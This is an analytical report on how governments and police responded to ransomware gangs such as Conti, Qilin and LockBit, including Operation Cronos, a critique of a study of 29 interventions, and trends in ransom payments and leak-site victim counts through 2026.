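Krebs added to the pressure on 11 November by naming a 36-year-old man in St Petersburg as Qilin's administrator. No police force has confirmed this. Leaked flight records suggest that the man has never flown out of Russia, so he is unlikely to leave the country as his alleged colleague did.

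### Why some responses were stronger

| | Irish health service | Ascension | Synnovis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang | Conti | Black Basta | Qilin |
| Ransom | Refused | No payment made public | No known payment |
| Free decryptor | Yes | Offered | None known |
| First public action against the gang | Domains seized after about 16 weeks | Official warning within four days | Arrest abroad after almost two years |
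| Gang two years later | Name gone, people probably in other gangs | Name gone, members in other gangs | Most active in the world |

Which country was attacked explains less about the government's response than one might expect. Ireland had the least power to strike back at a gang in Russia, yet its police took something from the gang within four months. The United States had the most power, but its only public response to the Ascension attack was a warning. By 2024 the war in Ukraine had ended Russia's brief cooperation over ransomware, so even a furious American government would have had much less to offer or threaten. This would explain why tinker, who was right to remember the response in 2021, was wrong to expect another like it, as far as anyone can tell.

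A paid ransom can give police money to recover or a trail to follow. The FBI recovered the ransom Colonial had paid, and the German police followed payments as they tracked down Qilin's members. When a victim refuses to pay, as the HSE did, there is no ransom to seize. But the HSE's refusal cost Conti a possible $20 million, which may well have hurt it more than losing some domains.

The clearest difference is where the criminals live. KillSec, another gang whose affiliates attacked hospitals, had members in Europe. Police closed it down in September 2026 and arrested its suspected operator, a 16-year-old in Spain, according to Infosecurity Magazine. British police arrested a teenager named Owen Flowers in September 2024 over an attack on London's transport network, and found him in the middle of hacking two American health-care companies. He and an accomplice each received five and a half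 years in prison, according to the National Crime Agency's *Two sentenced for hacking Transport for London*. Both belonged to Scattered Spider, a group that Qilin's leader says his gang has worked with. Neither case needed a national emergency because the police could reach the suspects.

Governments may have done more in secret. German police had infiltrated Qilin for months while the gang appeared to face no response, and something similar may have happened to Conti or Black Basta. Secret operations could at most support the claim that visible harm triggers a response, not the claim that the response limits growth, because Qilin had its best year while the police were watching.

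## What the cases share, and a study of 29 interventions

Governments responded very differently to the six notorious attacks below. The day counts run from the launch of the ransomware to the first known state action that took something from the gang, so official warnings and help for victims do not count.

| Attack and gang | Days to first known state action | Type of action | What the gang lost | What its people did next |
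|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 (DarkSide) | 31 at most, perhaps 20 | Seizure of ransom money | 63.7 bitcoins, probably one affiliate's | Had already closed; came back as BlackMatter |
| Irish health service, May 2021 (Conti) | About 112 | Seizure of web domains | Some of the domains it used in attacks | Carried on into 2022, then probably spread across other gangs |
| Kaseya, July 2021 (REvil) | 19 | Decryption key for victims, then hacking of its servers in October | Ransoms and control of its leak site | Leaders quit; one affiliate went to prison |
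| Change Healthcare, February 2024 (ALPHV) | None known; the FBI's raid came 64 days earlier | Takedown and decryptor, before the attack | Its old web address and some expected ransoms | Operators kept $22 million and closed |
| Ascension, May 2024 (Black Basta) | None known before the gang collapsed | None | Nothing, as far as is known | Moved to Cactus and other gangs |
| Synnovis, June 2024 (Qilin) | About 700 | Arrest in Japan, over a different attack | One of eight core members | Carried on and became the most active gang |

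Five of the six brands, all except Qilin, disappeared within about 13 months of the attack. This is not good evidence for the visibility claim, because only REvil's leaders clearly quit because of a state action. DarkSide's operators blamed a raid that nobody has confirmed. ALPHV's operators left with a stolen ransom, and Conti and Black Basta fell apart after someone leaked their private chats.

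More harmful attacks did not bring faster responses. The shortest delay in the table came after the Kaseya attack, which President Biden thought had done little damage. No public action against ALPHV followed the attack on Change Healthcare, which held up payments to American doctors for months.

Earlier police work explains the timing better. The FBI had been investigating DarkSide since 2020, and investigators had probably entered REvil's servers before the Kaseya attack. Infiltrating a gang can take months, so a government that starts on the day of an emergency is unlikely to achieve much that week. An emergency may still change what officials do with access they already have, though in ALPHV's case the FBI had used its access two months before the attack on Change Healthcare. This explanation is an inference from six cases, and a secret operation revealed later could contradict it.

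No government is known to have jailed a leader of any of these gangs, and the attackers below the leaders mostly moved to other gangs. The affiliate who attacked Change had allegedly joined RansomHub, a newer gang, by April 2024, according to Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* (2024). A former affiliate of Conti and Black Basta known as "Tramp" later ran a gang called Devman. According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), Interpol added him to its wanted list in January 2026, and all three of Devman's leak sites were offline by early February. Pursuing a person across brands may work better than pursuing a brand, though Devman could have closed for its own reasons.

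The table includes these six gangs because each carried out an attack that became notorious, so it cannot show whether gangs without such an attack escape the same treatment.

### LockBit, a raid with no single attack behind it

LockBit had operated since about 2020 and was the world's largest ransomware business when police raided it in February 2024. By then it had attacked more than 2,500 organisations and collected more than $500 million in ransoms, according to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026). Intel 471 estimates that it had as many as 7,000 victims and thinks this was the main reason police targeted the gang.

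No single attack is known to have triggered the raid, and police had already arrested a LockBit affiliate in June 2023, eight months earlier. The most likely reason for the operation is therefore the growing number of victims. Its effect is hard to separate from that of publicity, though, because LockBit's affiliates had attacked hospitals and its leader, who called himself LockBitSupp, was fond of marketing stunts.

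The raid on the LockBit gang, which police called Operation Cronos, began on the evening of 19 February 2024. The security company Trend Micro was monitoring the gang's sites, and its report *Unveiling the Fallout* shows them starting to fail at about 8 p.m. London time and displaying a notice from Britain's National Crime Agency an hour later. The next day the police brought back the leak site in its original design, but used the countdown timers that had threatened victims to announce upcoming press releases, indictments and news of arrests.

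Owenson (2024), in *How Law Enforcement's Ransomware Strategies Are Evolving*, lists 34 seized servers, 200 frozen cryptocurrency accounts and two arrests. Much of the operation was aimed at the trust between LockBit and its affiliates:

- The police published the usernames of more than 190 affiliates. Anyone who logged in to the affiliates' control panel found a personal message saying what investigators knew about them.
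- They announced that LockBit had kept the data of victims who had paid to have it deleted.
- They hinted that LockBitSupp had been talking to them, and within an hour people on the messaging service Telegram were calling him an informer.
- In May 2024 they named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and the United States charged him.

Two of the main Russian-language crime forums had already banned LockBitSupp, so he could not reassure his affiliates there. He reopened the leak site on 24 February, removed affiliates who had never brought in a ransom, and asked new ones for a deposit. He said the police had got in through a flaw in PHP, a common programming language for websites. Other criminals pointed out that the flaw had been public for more than six months.

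### How much Operation Cronos cost LockBit

LockBit's leak site soon filled up again, but much of the content was old. Trend Micro checked the first 95 victims posted after the raid and found that over two-thirds had been attacked before it. Most of the names in one March batch were ALPHV's victims. Trend Micro's monitoring picked up only one small group of new attacks in the three weeks after the raid. In one of them, the gang asked for $2,800, a tiny sum by LockBit's standards.

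Intel 471 found that LockBit listed 154 victims between the relaunch and 16 May 2024, 43% fewer than the 268 it listed in the same weeks of 2023. At least 48 of the 154 were repeats, and without them the fall is about 60%. In Britain, LockBit's average monthly attacks fell by 73%, according to Owenson, whose company sells intelligence about the criminal underground.

The longest record comes from *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle* (2025), by Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues in Yokohama and Delft. They checked LockBit's leak site every six hours for 532 days, from June 2023 to December 2024, and followed 1,856 victims to learn how quickly LockBit recovered and whether the recovery lasted.

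LockBit recovered its equipment quickly. Its leak site was back in five days, and the police had never touched the server that held the stolen files. The study reports reduced redundancy in LockBit's infrastructure, but its counts are mixed. The leak site had nine interchangeable addresses before the raid, seven after it, 20 in August and seven again at the end. The portal for negotiating with victims went from seven addresses to 27.

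Attacks recovered less well. The number of new victims listed surged on 10 May 2024, three days after the police named Khoroshev, but many of them had been listed before. The number levelled off after an arrest in August. It dropped sharply when police arrested four people connected with LockBit on 1 October, and was still falling when the study ended. Pa Pa and colleagues conclude that a single takedown disrupts a gang temporarily and that lasting damage may depend on following it up. LockBit's history fits this, but the study has no comparison gang. Khoroshev's naming, the arrests and rival gangs' offers all pushed affiliates away from LockBit, and data from one gang's leak site cannot show how much each contributed.

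The researchers also took a victim's disappearance from the site before its deadline as a sign of payment. Before the raid, many victims disappeared more than ten days early. Afterwards, nearly all who disappeared early did so in the last five days, and the probability of chance alone producing a difference this large was 0.002. The researchers infer that victims had become less afraid of LockBit and were waiting to see what happened. That is plausible, but a removal is not proof of payment, and shorter deadlines would produce the same pattern.

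After publishing a sample of a victim's data, LockBit sometimes listed a price for selling or deleting the rest, about $905,000 on average. Of the 83 victims listed with a price before the raid, 77 never reappeared on the site. The other six reappeared without a price, probably because the gang had given up on the money and released the files. The gang's loss was smaller than it sounds because most of these victims had already refused to pay.

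In May 2025 someone hacked LockBit and leaked its data, and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* called this the gang's final blow. Four months later LockBitSupp launched a new version, LockBit 5.0, on a crime forum and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. LockBit listed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth most of any gang in the world. Check Point Research confirmed the comeback but warned that some of the names might be recycled or invented. By these figures, LockBit had under 8% of the quarter's victims, compared with 20% to 30% before the raid.

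The comeback has since faded. LockBit posted fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026 and was out of the top ten by the third, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). A public tracker, RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, showed 18 new posts in the 30 days to 22 August. A researcher quoted in ITPro's *5 RaaS groups that should be on businesses' radars* took LockBit's return to fourth place as proof that ransomware is hard to suppress while the people behind it are free. That is still a fair point about LockBitSupp, who has outlasted a raid, an indictment and a hack, but his gang, once the biggest, is a minor one two and a half years after Operation Cronos.

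Of all the cases, Operation Cronos did the clearest lasting damage to a large gang that stayed in business, and no emergency prompted it. This suggests that patient police work can do the kind of damage that the visibility claim attributes to sudden reactions. One operation cannot establish that, so the next step is to look at many gangs.

### Which gangs the police go after

Meurs and colleagues made the first attempt to do this systematically. Their dataset contains 12,250 victims that 134 gangs had named on leak sites by 4 March 2024. To find interventions against these gangs, they ran 670 Google searches, pairing each gang with each of five types of intervention, and read the first three pages of results. They checked their findings against sanctions records and an industry map of the gangs. They also interviewed 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts, who told them about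 two arrests they had missed.

The study covers 29 interventions against 19 gangs. States did not carry out all of them. The study also counts actions by security companies, and Ukrainian activists took down the leak site of a gang called Trigona.

The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a gang changes the odds of an intervention when the others stay the same. A positive coefficient in the table means higher odds. A p-value below 0.05 is usually taken as a sign that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

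| Characteristic of the gang | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Victims with more than 500 employees | 0.45 | 0.023 |
| Victims in critical sectors | −0.26 | 0.224 |
| Victims in technology-intensive sectors | −0.22 | 0.244 |
| Victims in the United States | −0.04 | 0.667 |
| Victims whose data the gang published | −0.13 | 0.066 |
| How long its leak site stayed up | −0.01 | 0.015 |

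Only the number of victims and the number of large victims raised a gang's odds of facing an intervention. Taken literally, each additional large company raised the odds by more than half, although effects of that size cannot hold for a gang with hundreds of victims. According to the paper's summary, gangs whose leak sites stayed up longer were also more likely to face an intervention, but the coefficient has the opposite sign.

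These results support the idea that police pursue gangs according to how many victims they accumulate. One police officer interviewed said that gangs with fewer than about 20 victims "are not that interesting". The timing also fits, since gangs that faced several kinds of action at once had been naming victims for 604 days on average beforehand, and gangs that faced an arrest had been doing so for 399 days. If public alarm were the main trigger, one might expect some of these delays to be shorter.

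But the regression is a weak test of the threshold claim, because the study doesn't measure publicity, such as headlines or hours of disruption. The label "critical" is also very broad. It follows a European Union law on network security that covers dozens of industries, and about half of the victims with an identified sector fall under it. An effect confined to a few pipelines and hospital systems would not show up in a group that size.

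The number of victims may be a proxy for publicity, since a gang with hundreds of large victims is constantly in the news. The search method adds to the problem because an arrest in an obscure gang is less likely to reach the first three pages of Google than one in LockBit. The results may therefore partly reflect which interventions got written about. The paper acknowledges this bias.

Most of the 19 gangs in the study drew state action by attacking many organisations, which weakens the claim that a single shocking attack is what triggers it. A few extreme attacks may still speed up an investigation that the number of attacks had already prompted, as seems to have happened with Colonial and Kaseya.

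### What happened after the interventions

Twelve of the 29 interventions came too late to test. In four of them the gang had already stopped naming victims, and in eight it had already changed its name. Judging by their dates, all five sanctions belong in this group, because each came after the gang's last listed victim. The United States and Britain sanctioned people connected with Conti in February 2023, nearly eight months after the gang named its last victim, and again that September. Identifying people well enough to sanction them takes a long time, and gangs do not last long. These late actions can count as evidence that a gang provoked a response, but they cannot have limited the brand's growth.

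The other 17 interventions targeted gangs that the researchers considered active. The gang then continued to name victims in eight cases, stopped in seven, and rebranded in two. Meurs and colleagues report that nearly half of the interventions led gangs to cease operations, with little sign that the crime moved elsewhere. That figure refers to the seven cases, which are 41% of the 17 and 24% of all 29.

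The paper sometimes calls these 17 gangs, but they are 17 interventions, and some gangs appear twice. The eight that continued are really six gangs, because Cl0p and LockBit each faced two. The seven stops need more correction:

- Egregor counts twice, for an arrest and for a takedown six days later.
- DarkSide counts as a stop, although the study's own appendix lists it as having rebranded as BlackMatter.
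- One stop is a sanction. By elimination it must be the one against either Babuk or BlogXX, and both of those gangs had named their last victim more than a year before.

If each gang is counted once and DarkSide is reclassified as a rebrand, six gangs continued, four stopped (Egregor, Hive, NetWalker and Ragnar Locker) and three rebranded (DarkSide, Prometheus and REvil).

Even those four did not all end cleanly. Hive's operators said they had sold their software to a gang called Hunters International. The paper's main text does not count this as a rebrand, but its appendix does. Intel 471 found strong technical similarities between NetWalker and a later gang called Alpha, though Alpha had only 13 victims in the first four months of 2024. Egregor was itself a successor to an older gang, Maze. The study lists a rebrand only if someone wrote about it publicly, and it does not track affiliates.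 Its finding that little crime moved elsewhere is therefore based only on tracking brand names.

### Whether the gangs would have closed anyway

Meurs and colleagues used a binomial test to show that seven stops in 17 was more than chance. The test measures how unlikely a count would be if each case had the same fixed probability of stopping. They describe the baseline as zero, but they probably used 5%, which gives exactly their published p-value for rebranding, 0.2078. Seven stops in 17 is well above a 5% rate. However, the result means little unless close to 5% of gangs would have stopped without any intervention.

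Many gangs stop on their own. The paper lists five that shut themselves down and 19 cases of rebranding. It counts only two of the rebrandings as following an intervention. Fourteen gangs active in the last quarter of 2025 had disappeared by the first quarter of 2026, according to Check Point Research.

The share of gangs that close in a given month depends on which gangs are counted. If every gang had a constant risk of closing that matched the 70-day average lifespan of 2022, about 35% would close in any month. Six of 17 would then be expected to stop within a month of an intervention that had no effect, and seven would be unremarkable. But the gangs that faced interventions lasted longer. Their leak sites stayed up for roughly 500 days on average, which implies that about 6% of them would close in any month, so the 5% baseline is reasonable for those gangs.

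The dates when gangs named their last victims are better evidence than the test. Hive and NetWalker named theirs on the day police took down their sites, and Egregor on the day of the arrests. Ragnar Locker named its last victim five days before its takedown. Four gangs are unlikely to have closed by coincidence within a week of a police operation. So some interventions end brands, and a few clearly pass the damage test.

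All four had faced both an arrest and a takedown. That supports the police officer who told the researchers that a combination works better because the criminals cannot tell how much the police know. But the two largest gangs of 2023 carried on, LockBit after an arrest and a takedown, and ALPHV after a takedown and a decryptor. The interventions that worked cleanly were against smaller criminal operations, which is a problem for a claim about outlaws that have grown large.

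The paper's main advice to police is to carry out small, varied interventions often instead of relying on one big operation. The results give this little support. The study never compares gangs that faced frequent small actions with those that faced a single large one. REvil faced the most interventions, five, but four of them came after it had named its last victim. LockBit's decline after repeated arrests, which the Yokohama and Delft researchers reported, is better evidence for the advice than anything in the regression.

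### Victims a month, before and after

Meurs and colleagues compare the number of victims before and after the intervention for gangs that continued, and some of the drops look very large. ALPHV had 687 victims before the FBI's raid and 64 after it, and LockBit had 1,574 before Operation Cronos and 19 after. According to the paper's abstract, gangs that continued had fewer victims after an intervention.

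Its own tests do not support this. Across nine pairs of figures, the difference in the number of victims had a p-value of 0.143 on one test and 0.160 on another, and the number rose in three of the nine. The only statistically significant result was a fall in the share of victims from technology companies, with a p-value of 0.039, which could easily be chance among five comparisons. Nine pairs, two of which overlap with two others, are also too few to rule out a large effect.

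The more basic trouble is that the periods are unequal. "Before" covers the gang's whole life up to the intervention, and "after" covers whatever time was left until the data end on 4 March 2024. For ALPHV that was 76 days, and for LockBit 13. Dividing by the length of each period gives a very different picture:

| Gang and intervention | Victims before | Victims after | A month before | A month after |
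|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPHV, takedown and decryptor, December 2023 | 687 | 64 | About 27 | About 26 |
| LockBit, Operation Cronos, February 2024 | 1,574 | 19 | About 82 | About 45 |
| Cl0p, frozen ransom, July 2022 | 131 | 399 | About 5 | About 20 |
| Avaddon, decryptor, January 2021 | 23 | 173 | About 17 | About 36 |

The monthly figures are calculated from the study's numbers. ALPHV appeared in November 2021, so its 687 victims are spread over about 25 months. LockBit's figure is counted from the affiliate's arrest on 15 June 2023, when it had 902 victims. It had 1,574 by 20 February 2024, which makes 672 in 250 days. Cl0p's figure is counted the same way, from an arrest in June 2021. Avaddon's period starts on 4 December 2020, when the study's data became complete enough to use, and ends when the gang closed in June 2021.

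By this measure, ALPHV's pace barely changed, LockBit's fell by almost half, and the other two gangs sped up after an intervention. Cl0p's increase does not show that freezing its money helped it, because the gang attacks in bursts by exploiting a flaw in some widely used program, and a single campaign in early 2025 produced about 390 victims. A gang of Cl0p's size could presumably afford to lose the frozen money, which was a ransom from Maastricht University. The university got back more than it had paid because Bitcoin had risen.

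ALPHV's result depends on the baseline. The long-run average includes the gang's early months, when it was small, and it was attacking faster by late 2023. Intel 471 counted 89 victims in the 75 days before the raid and 63 in the 75 days after, a fall of 29%. This comparison is fairer because it uses the gang's recent pace, although 75 days is a short time and leak sites always lag behind attacks. The raid probably reduced the number of ALPHV's victims, perhaps by a quarter to a third, in the eleven weeks before the gang closed.

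Thirteen days of LockBit data are far too few to measure anything. The leak site was down for the first few days, which exaggerates the drop, and most of the early names were repeats, which hides part of it. The fall of almost half roughly matches Intel 471's three-month comparison, but with so little data the match is partly luck.

The cut-off date also determines how the study classifies its two biggest cases, ALPHV and LockBit. It records both as gangs that continued after an intervention. But the data end on 4 March 2024, the day before ALPHV's operators announced that they were closing. By the end of that year, ALPHV had gone and LockBit was in steep decline.

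## Whether ransomware as a whole shrank, and how gangs changed their targets

ALPHV and LockBit collected more ransom money than any other gangs between 2022 and 2024. By the end of 2024, ALPHV had closed and LockBit was shrinking, but their affiliates could join other gangs, so ransomware as a whole could still have grown. Total ransom income has not clearly grown since 2021, although gangs claim about three times as many victims as they did in early 2024.

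### What the gangs collected

Chainalysis has the longest series of yearly totals. Cable and colleagues report that the firm combines its tracing with information from police, financial institutions and companies that help victims, but does not publish the addresses it counts, so outsiders cannot check its totals. Cable and colleagues' public dataset records about a quarter as much money as Chainalysis reported for 2019 to 2023.

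The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) provides a partly independent check. Banks and other financial firms report suspicious transactions to it, and FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) sorts the ransomware reports by the date of the attack. Its totals leave out ransoms that no firm reported, and they can include attempted payments or count the same payment twice.

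| Year | Chainalysis: ransoms traced | FinCEN: ransoms reported | FinCEN: incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $905 million | – | – |
| 2021 | $983 million | – | 1,403 |
| 2022 | $567 million | About $620 million | 1,206 |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 1,512 |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million | 1,476 |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | – | – |

Chainalysis traced only $220 million in ransom income for 2019. That income roughly quadrupled in 2020 and has moved up and down since. FinCEN's 2022 figure is an estimate based on the 77% rise it reports for 2023. Its yearly figures add up to nearly $2.5 billion, but it gives the three-year total as "more than $2.1 billion", so its totals are only approximate.

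Chainalysis's first estimates have tended to be too low, because it links more addresses to gangs over time. It first put the 2020 total at $350 million. It later raised its 2022 total by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, and the table appears to use the higher figure. Its latest report, *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), raised the 2024 total from $813 million to $892 million. The same report gave a fall of 8% for 2025, but a similar upward revision would cancel that fall, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million. The fall in 2024 is more certain, since both series show it.

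### What the gangs claimed

Counts of victims named on leak sites moved in the opposite direction. The next table combines three Check Point reports, *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025*, *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026*, with Help Net Security's summary of the company's newest figures.

| Quarter | Victims named | Active gangs | Ten largest gangs' share of victims |
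|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 977 | – | – |
| July to September 2025 | 1,592 | 85 | 56% |
| October to December 2025 | 2,416 | – | – |
| January to March 2026 | 2,122 | More than 70 | 71% |
| April to June 2026 | 2,139 | 91 | – |
| July to September 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% |

The dataset of Meurs and colleagues contains 12,250 victims from December 2020 to March 2024, or a little over 300 a month. That is close to Check Point's monthly average for the first quarter of 2024. By the third quarter of 2026, the average was above 900.

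Other companies get different numbers because they watch different sites and treat repeats differently. Nord Security counted 2,894 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, up 9% on the previous quarter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). Comparitech counted 2,627, up 27%, according to the magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026), and only 247 of those victims had confirmed an attack. All three companies found that the number rose by at least half in a year.

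Some of the names that gangs publish don't come from new attacks. The gang DeadLock published most of its victims in one batch in July 2026, and they seem to have been older cases. The incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied them from other gangs' sites in 2025.

### Why payments and victim counts diverge

Leak-site posts can increase without any rise in attacks, because the sites mostly list victims who have not paid. If gangs attack 1,000 companies and name everyone who refuses to pay, a fall in the payment rate from 60% to 25% raises the number of names from 400 to 750, while the gangs earn much less. *Are ransomware victims paying less*, from the security training company SANS, suggests this as a possible reason for the growth in leak-site posts.

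How much of the growth this explains depends on which estimate of the payment rate is right. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's estimates that about 63% of victims paid in 2024 and about 28% in 2025. That fall would nearly double the number of names even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The number of names rose by 50%, so if these estimates are right, there were about a quarter fewer attacks in 2025 than in 2024.

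Coveware, which negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims, found that the payment rate among its clients fell much less, from 28% in early 2024 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to IT-Connect's *Ransomware*. At those rates, there would have been about 40% more attacks. Chainalysis presents its low rate as a result of the gap between claims and payments, so it may have calculated the rate from leak-site counts, which would make the first calculation circular. Attacks more likely rose than not, but the published figures do not prove it.

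Changes in method also make the two measures diverge. Gangs increasingly steal data without encrypting anything, which is quicker and lets one gang hit many companies at once, but few of those victims pay. The totals also depend heavily on a few large ransoms. In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware's average payment rose 176% to $1.88 million while the median halved to $150,000, mainly because a gang called Silent Ransom threatened to publish law firms' confidential records.

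### More gangs, and affiliates who move

Ransomware strains were already much shorter-lived by 2022, and new names have kept appearing. Of the 117 gangs that claimed a victim in the third quarter of 2026, 42 had never done so before. One newcomer, Orova, listed 35 victims in August and two in September.

The ten largest gangs' share of victims rose from 56% to 71% over the winter of 2025–26, then fell below half, so the trade has not fragmented steadily. Income is probably concentrated among a few gangs, despite the many names in use. FinCEN identified 267 strains in three years, and the ten that earned most took about $1.5 billion, well over half of the money.

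In the third quarter of 2026, gangs outside the top ten averaged 13 or 14 victims each. One police officer thinks a gang becomes interesting at about 20 victims, and many of these gangs may be below that number. Nobody has shown that their members chose to stay small for that reason. Starting a gang has also become cheaper. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures the security firm Darkweb IQ gave Chainalysis. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall partly to automation.

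Affiliates carry their skills from one gang to the next. The founder of The Gentlemen, which competes with Qilin for first place, appears to have run one of Qilin's best affiliate crews. Nord Security says he fell out with Qilin over an unpaid cut, lost his case on a criminal forum, and then drew former colleagues away by offering them 90% of each ransom. After The Gentlemen's internal data leaked, Check Point estimated that a core team of about nine people ran the operation. LockBit's former affiliates seem to have joined other gangs and stayed there when LockBit relaunched.

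Check Point concluded that police mostly target gangs' core members and servers, and that affiliates then move to other gangs or start new ones, so attacks dip only briefly. *India among top 10 ransomware hit nations in Q3 2025 says Checkpoint* gives the company's estimate of a steady 520 to 540 victims a month despite the takedowns. Cable and colleagues used wallet data to show that several gangs' ransoms ended up in the same places, but their payments stop in December 2023, and the two groups of addresses that led them to most of the new payments had gone quiet by October. Their data therefore cannot show what ALPHV's and LockBit's affiliates earned after the raids.

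### The promises of May 2021

In the week after the Colonial attack, people across the ransomware business tried to look less dangerous. XSS, a large Russian-language forum, banned ransomware business, and Exploit, another one, followed. REvil told affiliates to leave hospitals, schools and governments alone and to get its approval before locking any victim's files. Avaddon announced similar limits. BlackMatter, DarkSide's successor, opened in July and published a list of exempt targets that included hospitals, power plants and the oil and gas industry.

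The forum bans made recruiting affiliates more awkward but did not stop it. A new forum, Ramp, opened that July and welcomed ransomware gangs, and ALPHV later had a representative there.

Some operators broke their promises within weeks. REvil's affiliates attacked the meat producer JBS by early June and Kaseya's customers in July. In September BlackMatter attacked New Cooperative, a grain cooperative in Iowa, and rejected its argument that it was critical infrastructure because it was part of the food supply. Because operators set these rules themselves, they could also decide how to interpret them or drop them, as ALPHV did in December 2023.

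Health care remained a common target:

- FinCEN counted 389 health-care incidents from 2022 to 2024, about 9% of the total, and they brought gangs $305 million. Only financial firms paid more.
- Check Point put health care at a steady 8% of leak-site victims in late 2025, even though some of the large gangs often avoid it to limit scrutiny.
- The consultancy S-RM found 21 different gangs attacking health-care organisations among its 2025 cases, more than in any other sector, according to IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply*.
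- Comparitech found that attacks on health care rose 39% between the second and third quarters of 2026, faster than attacks overall.

None of these figures predate May 2021, so they cannot show whether gangs would have attacked even more hospitals without the promises. The health-care label also covers clinics and other health-care businesses. But sparing health care costs a gang money. According to FinCEN, the average health-care incident was worth about $785,000, compared with about $625,000 in manufacturing. Check Point thinks gangs mostly choose victims by how easily they can get in, so a ban on attacking hospitals requires affiliates to turn down access they already have.

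Fear of a government response has changed how gangs collect ransoms from hospitals more than whether they attack them. Gangs have been more willing to limit the harm afterward, as Conti and Black Basta did by providing free decryptors.

### Did gangs move to smaller victims?

A gang that wanted to avoid attention could also attack smaller companies. Corsin Camichel, the founder of eCrime.ch, which tracks victims listed on leak sites, told Chainalysis that he sees "fewer large, headline-grabbing intrusions" and more attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. He says this is because gangs assume small victims pay faster.

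The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* draws the opposite conclusion from the same Chainalysis report. It says that more gangs are concentrating on larger victims, citing a rise in the median payment from about $13,000 in 2024 to about $60,000 in 2025. That is weak evidence, since the median also rises when the smallest victims stop paying. Even the 2025 figure is far below FinCEN's 2024 median of about $155,000, which suggests that Chainalysis traces many small ransoms that American financial firms never report.

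Coveware records the size of its clients directly. Their median size was 362 employees in the third quarter of 2025, up 27% from the previous quarter, and it reached 750 in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, companies with more than 10,000 employees made up 19% of its cases, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). This increase is evidence against a shift to small victims, although companies that can afford a negotiator are probably larger than the average victim.

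Small and medium-sized firms made up 78% of the Australian organisations named on leak sites in 2025, by S-RM's count. Part of the reason may be that smaller firms are worse at stopping attacks. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% for those with 3,001 to 5,000.

Gangs probably differ in how they operate. According to Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025), Akira attacks as many companies as it can, whatever their size, and gets paid more often than average. Data-theft gangs trick staff at large companies into giving them access. Neither approach looks like an attempt to avoid public attention. Nor do the attacks of 2025, including one on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that stopped production in several countries and cost an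 estimated £1.9 billion. In *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026), Coveware does expect gangs to become smaller to reduce "overhead costs and risks", but it does not specify whether it means the risk of arrest.

### Why payments stopped growing

Researchers and companies in the field offer several explanations, and the data can rule out some of them for particular years.

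**The war in Ukraine** works best as an explanation for 2022, when traced payments fell 42%. Cable and colleagues name the invasion and police action as likely causes. Many gangs had members on both sides of the war, which also prompted the leak of Conti's chats. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* lists war fatigue and a shortage of skilled people among the gangs' problems. But payments nearly doubled in 2023 while the war went on, so it cannot explain much of what happened later. REvil had also collapsed only a few months before the invasion, and the yearly totals cannot separate the effects of the two events.

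Better backups let victims restore their files without a decryptor. In July 2026 a Coveware specialist told ASCII.jp, a Japanese technology site, that backups and spending on security had helped push the share of clients who pay down to a record 19%. S-RM found that 88% of victims had backups and 69% had mostly usable ones, the third yearly improvement in a row, but 30% of victims with fully usable backups still paid. Backups don't help when a gang steals a company's data without encrypting it. Coveware's payment rate in those cases also fell to a record low of 15%, so something besides backups must be persuading those companies to refuse.

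Distrust of the gangs is the obvious possible explanation. Police found that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete, and ALPHV's affiliate demanded a second ransom for Change's data. Similar cases keep appearing. The software company Klue reportedly paid a gang called Icarus in June 2026 to delete customer records, but another gang then produced samples of them. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid The Gentlemen, which then began listing MIP's clients. Coveware told ASCII.jp of a victim who had paid eight times.

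Distrust after the scandals of 2024 cannot account for most of the decline, though, because more than four-fifths of it came earlier. Coveware's payment rate fell from 85% in early 2019 to 28% by early 2024, when the LockBit and Change cases were only just becoming public.

Two other sources found no decline in the payment rate. Among S-RM's clients, 24% paid in 2025, up from 14% in 2024. Sophos found that 48% of victims whose files were encrypted paid, about the same as its four-year average, though this is a narrower group than Coveware's. Even so, the fall in the payment rate is less certain than the headlines about record lows suggest.

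The best evidence that police action reduced ransom payments comes from 2024. FinCEN notes that payments fell after the operations against ALPHV and LockBit. Those two gangs collected about $648 million of the ransoms in FinCEN's three years of data. Most of that must have come before the operations, so together they had been earning very roughly $300 million a year. FinCEN's total fell by about $370 million in 2024, as one would expect if the two gangs lost most of their income and other gangs did not replace it that year.

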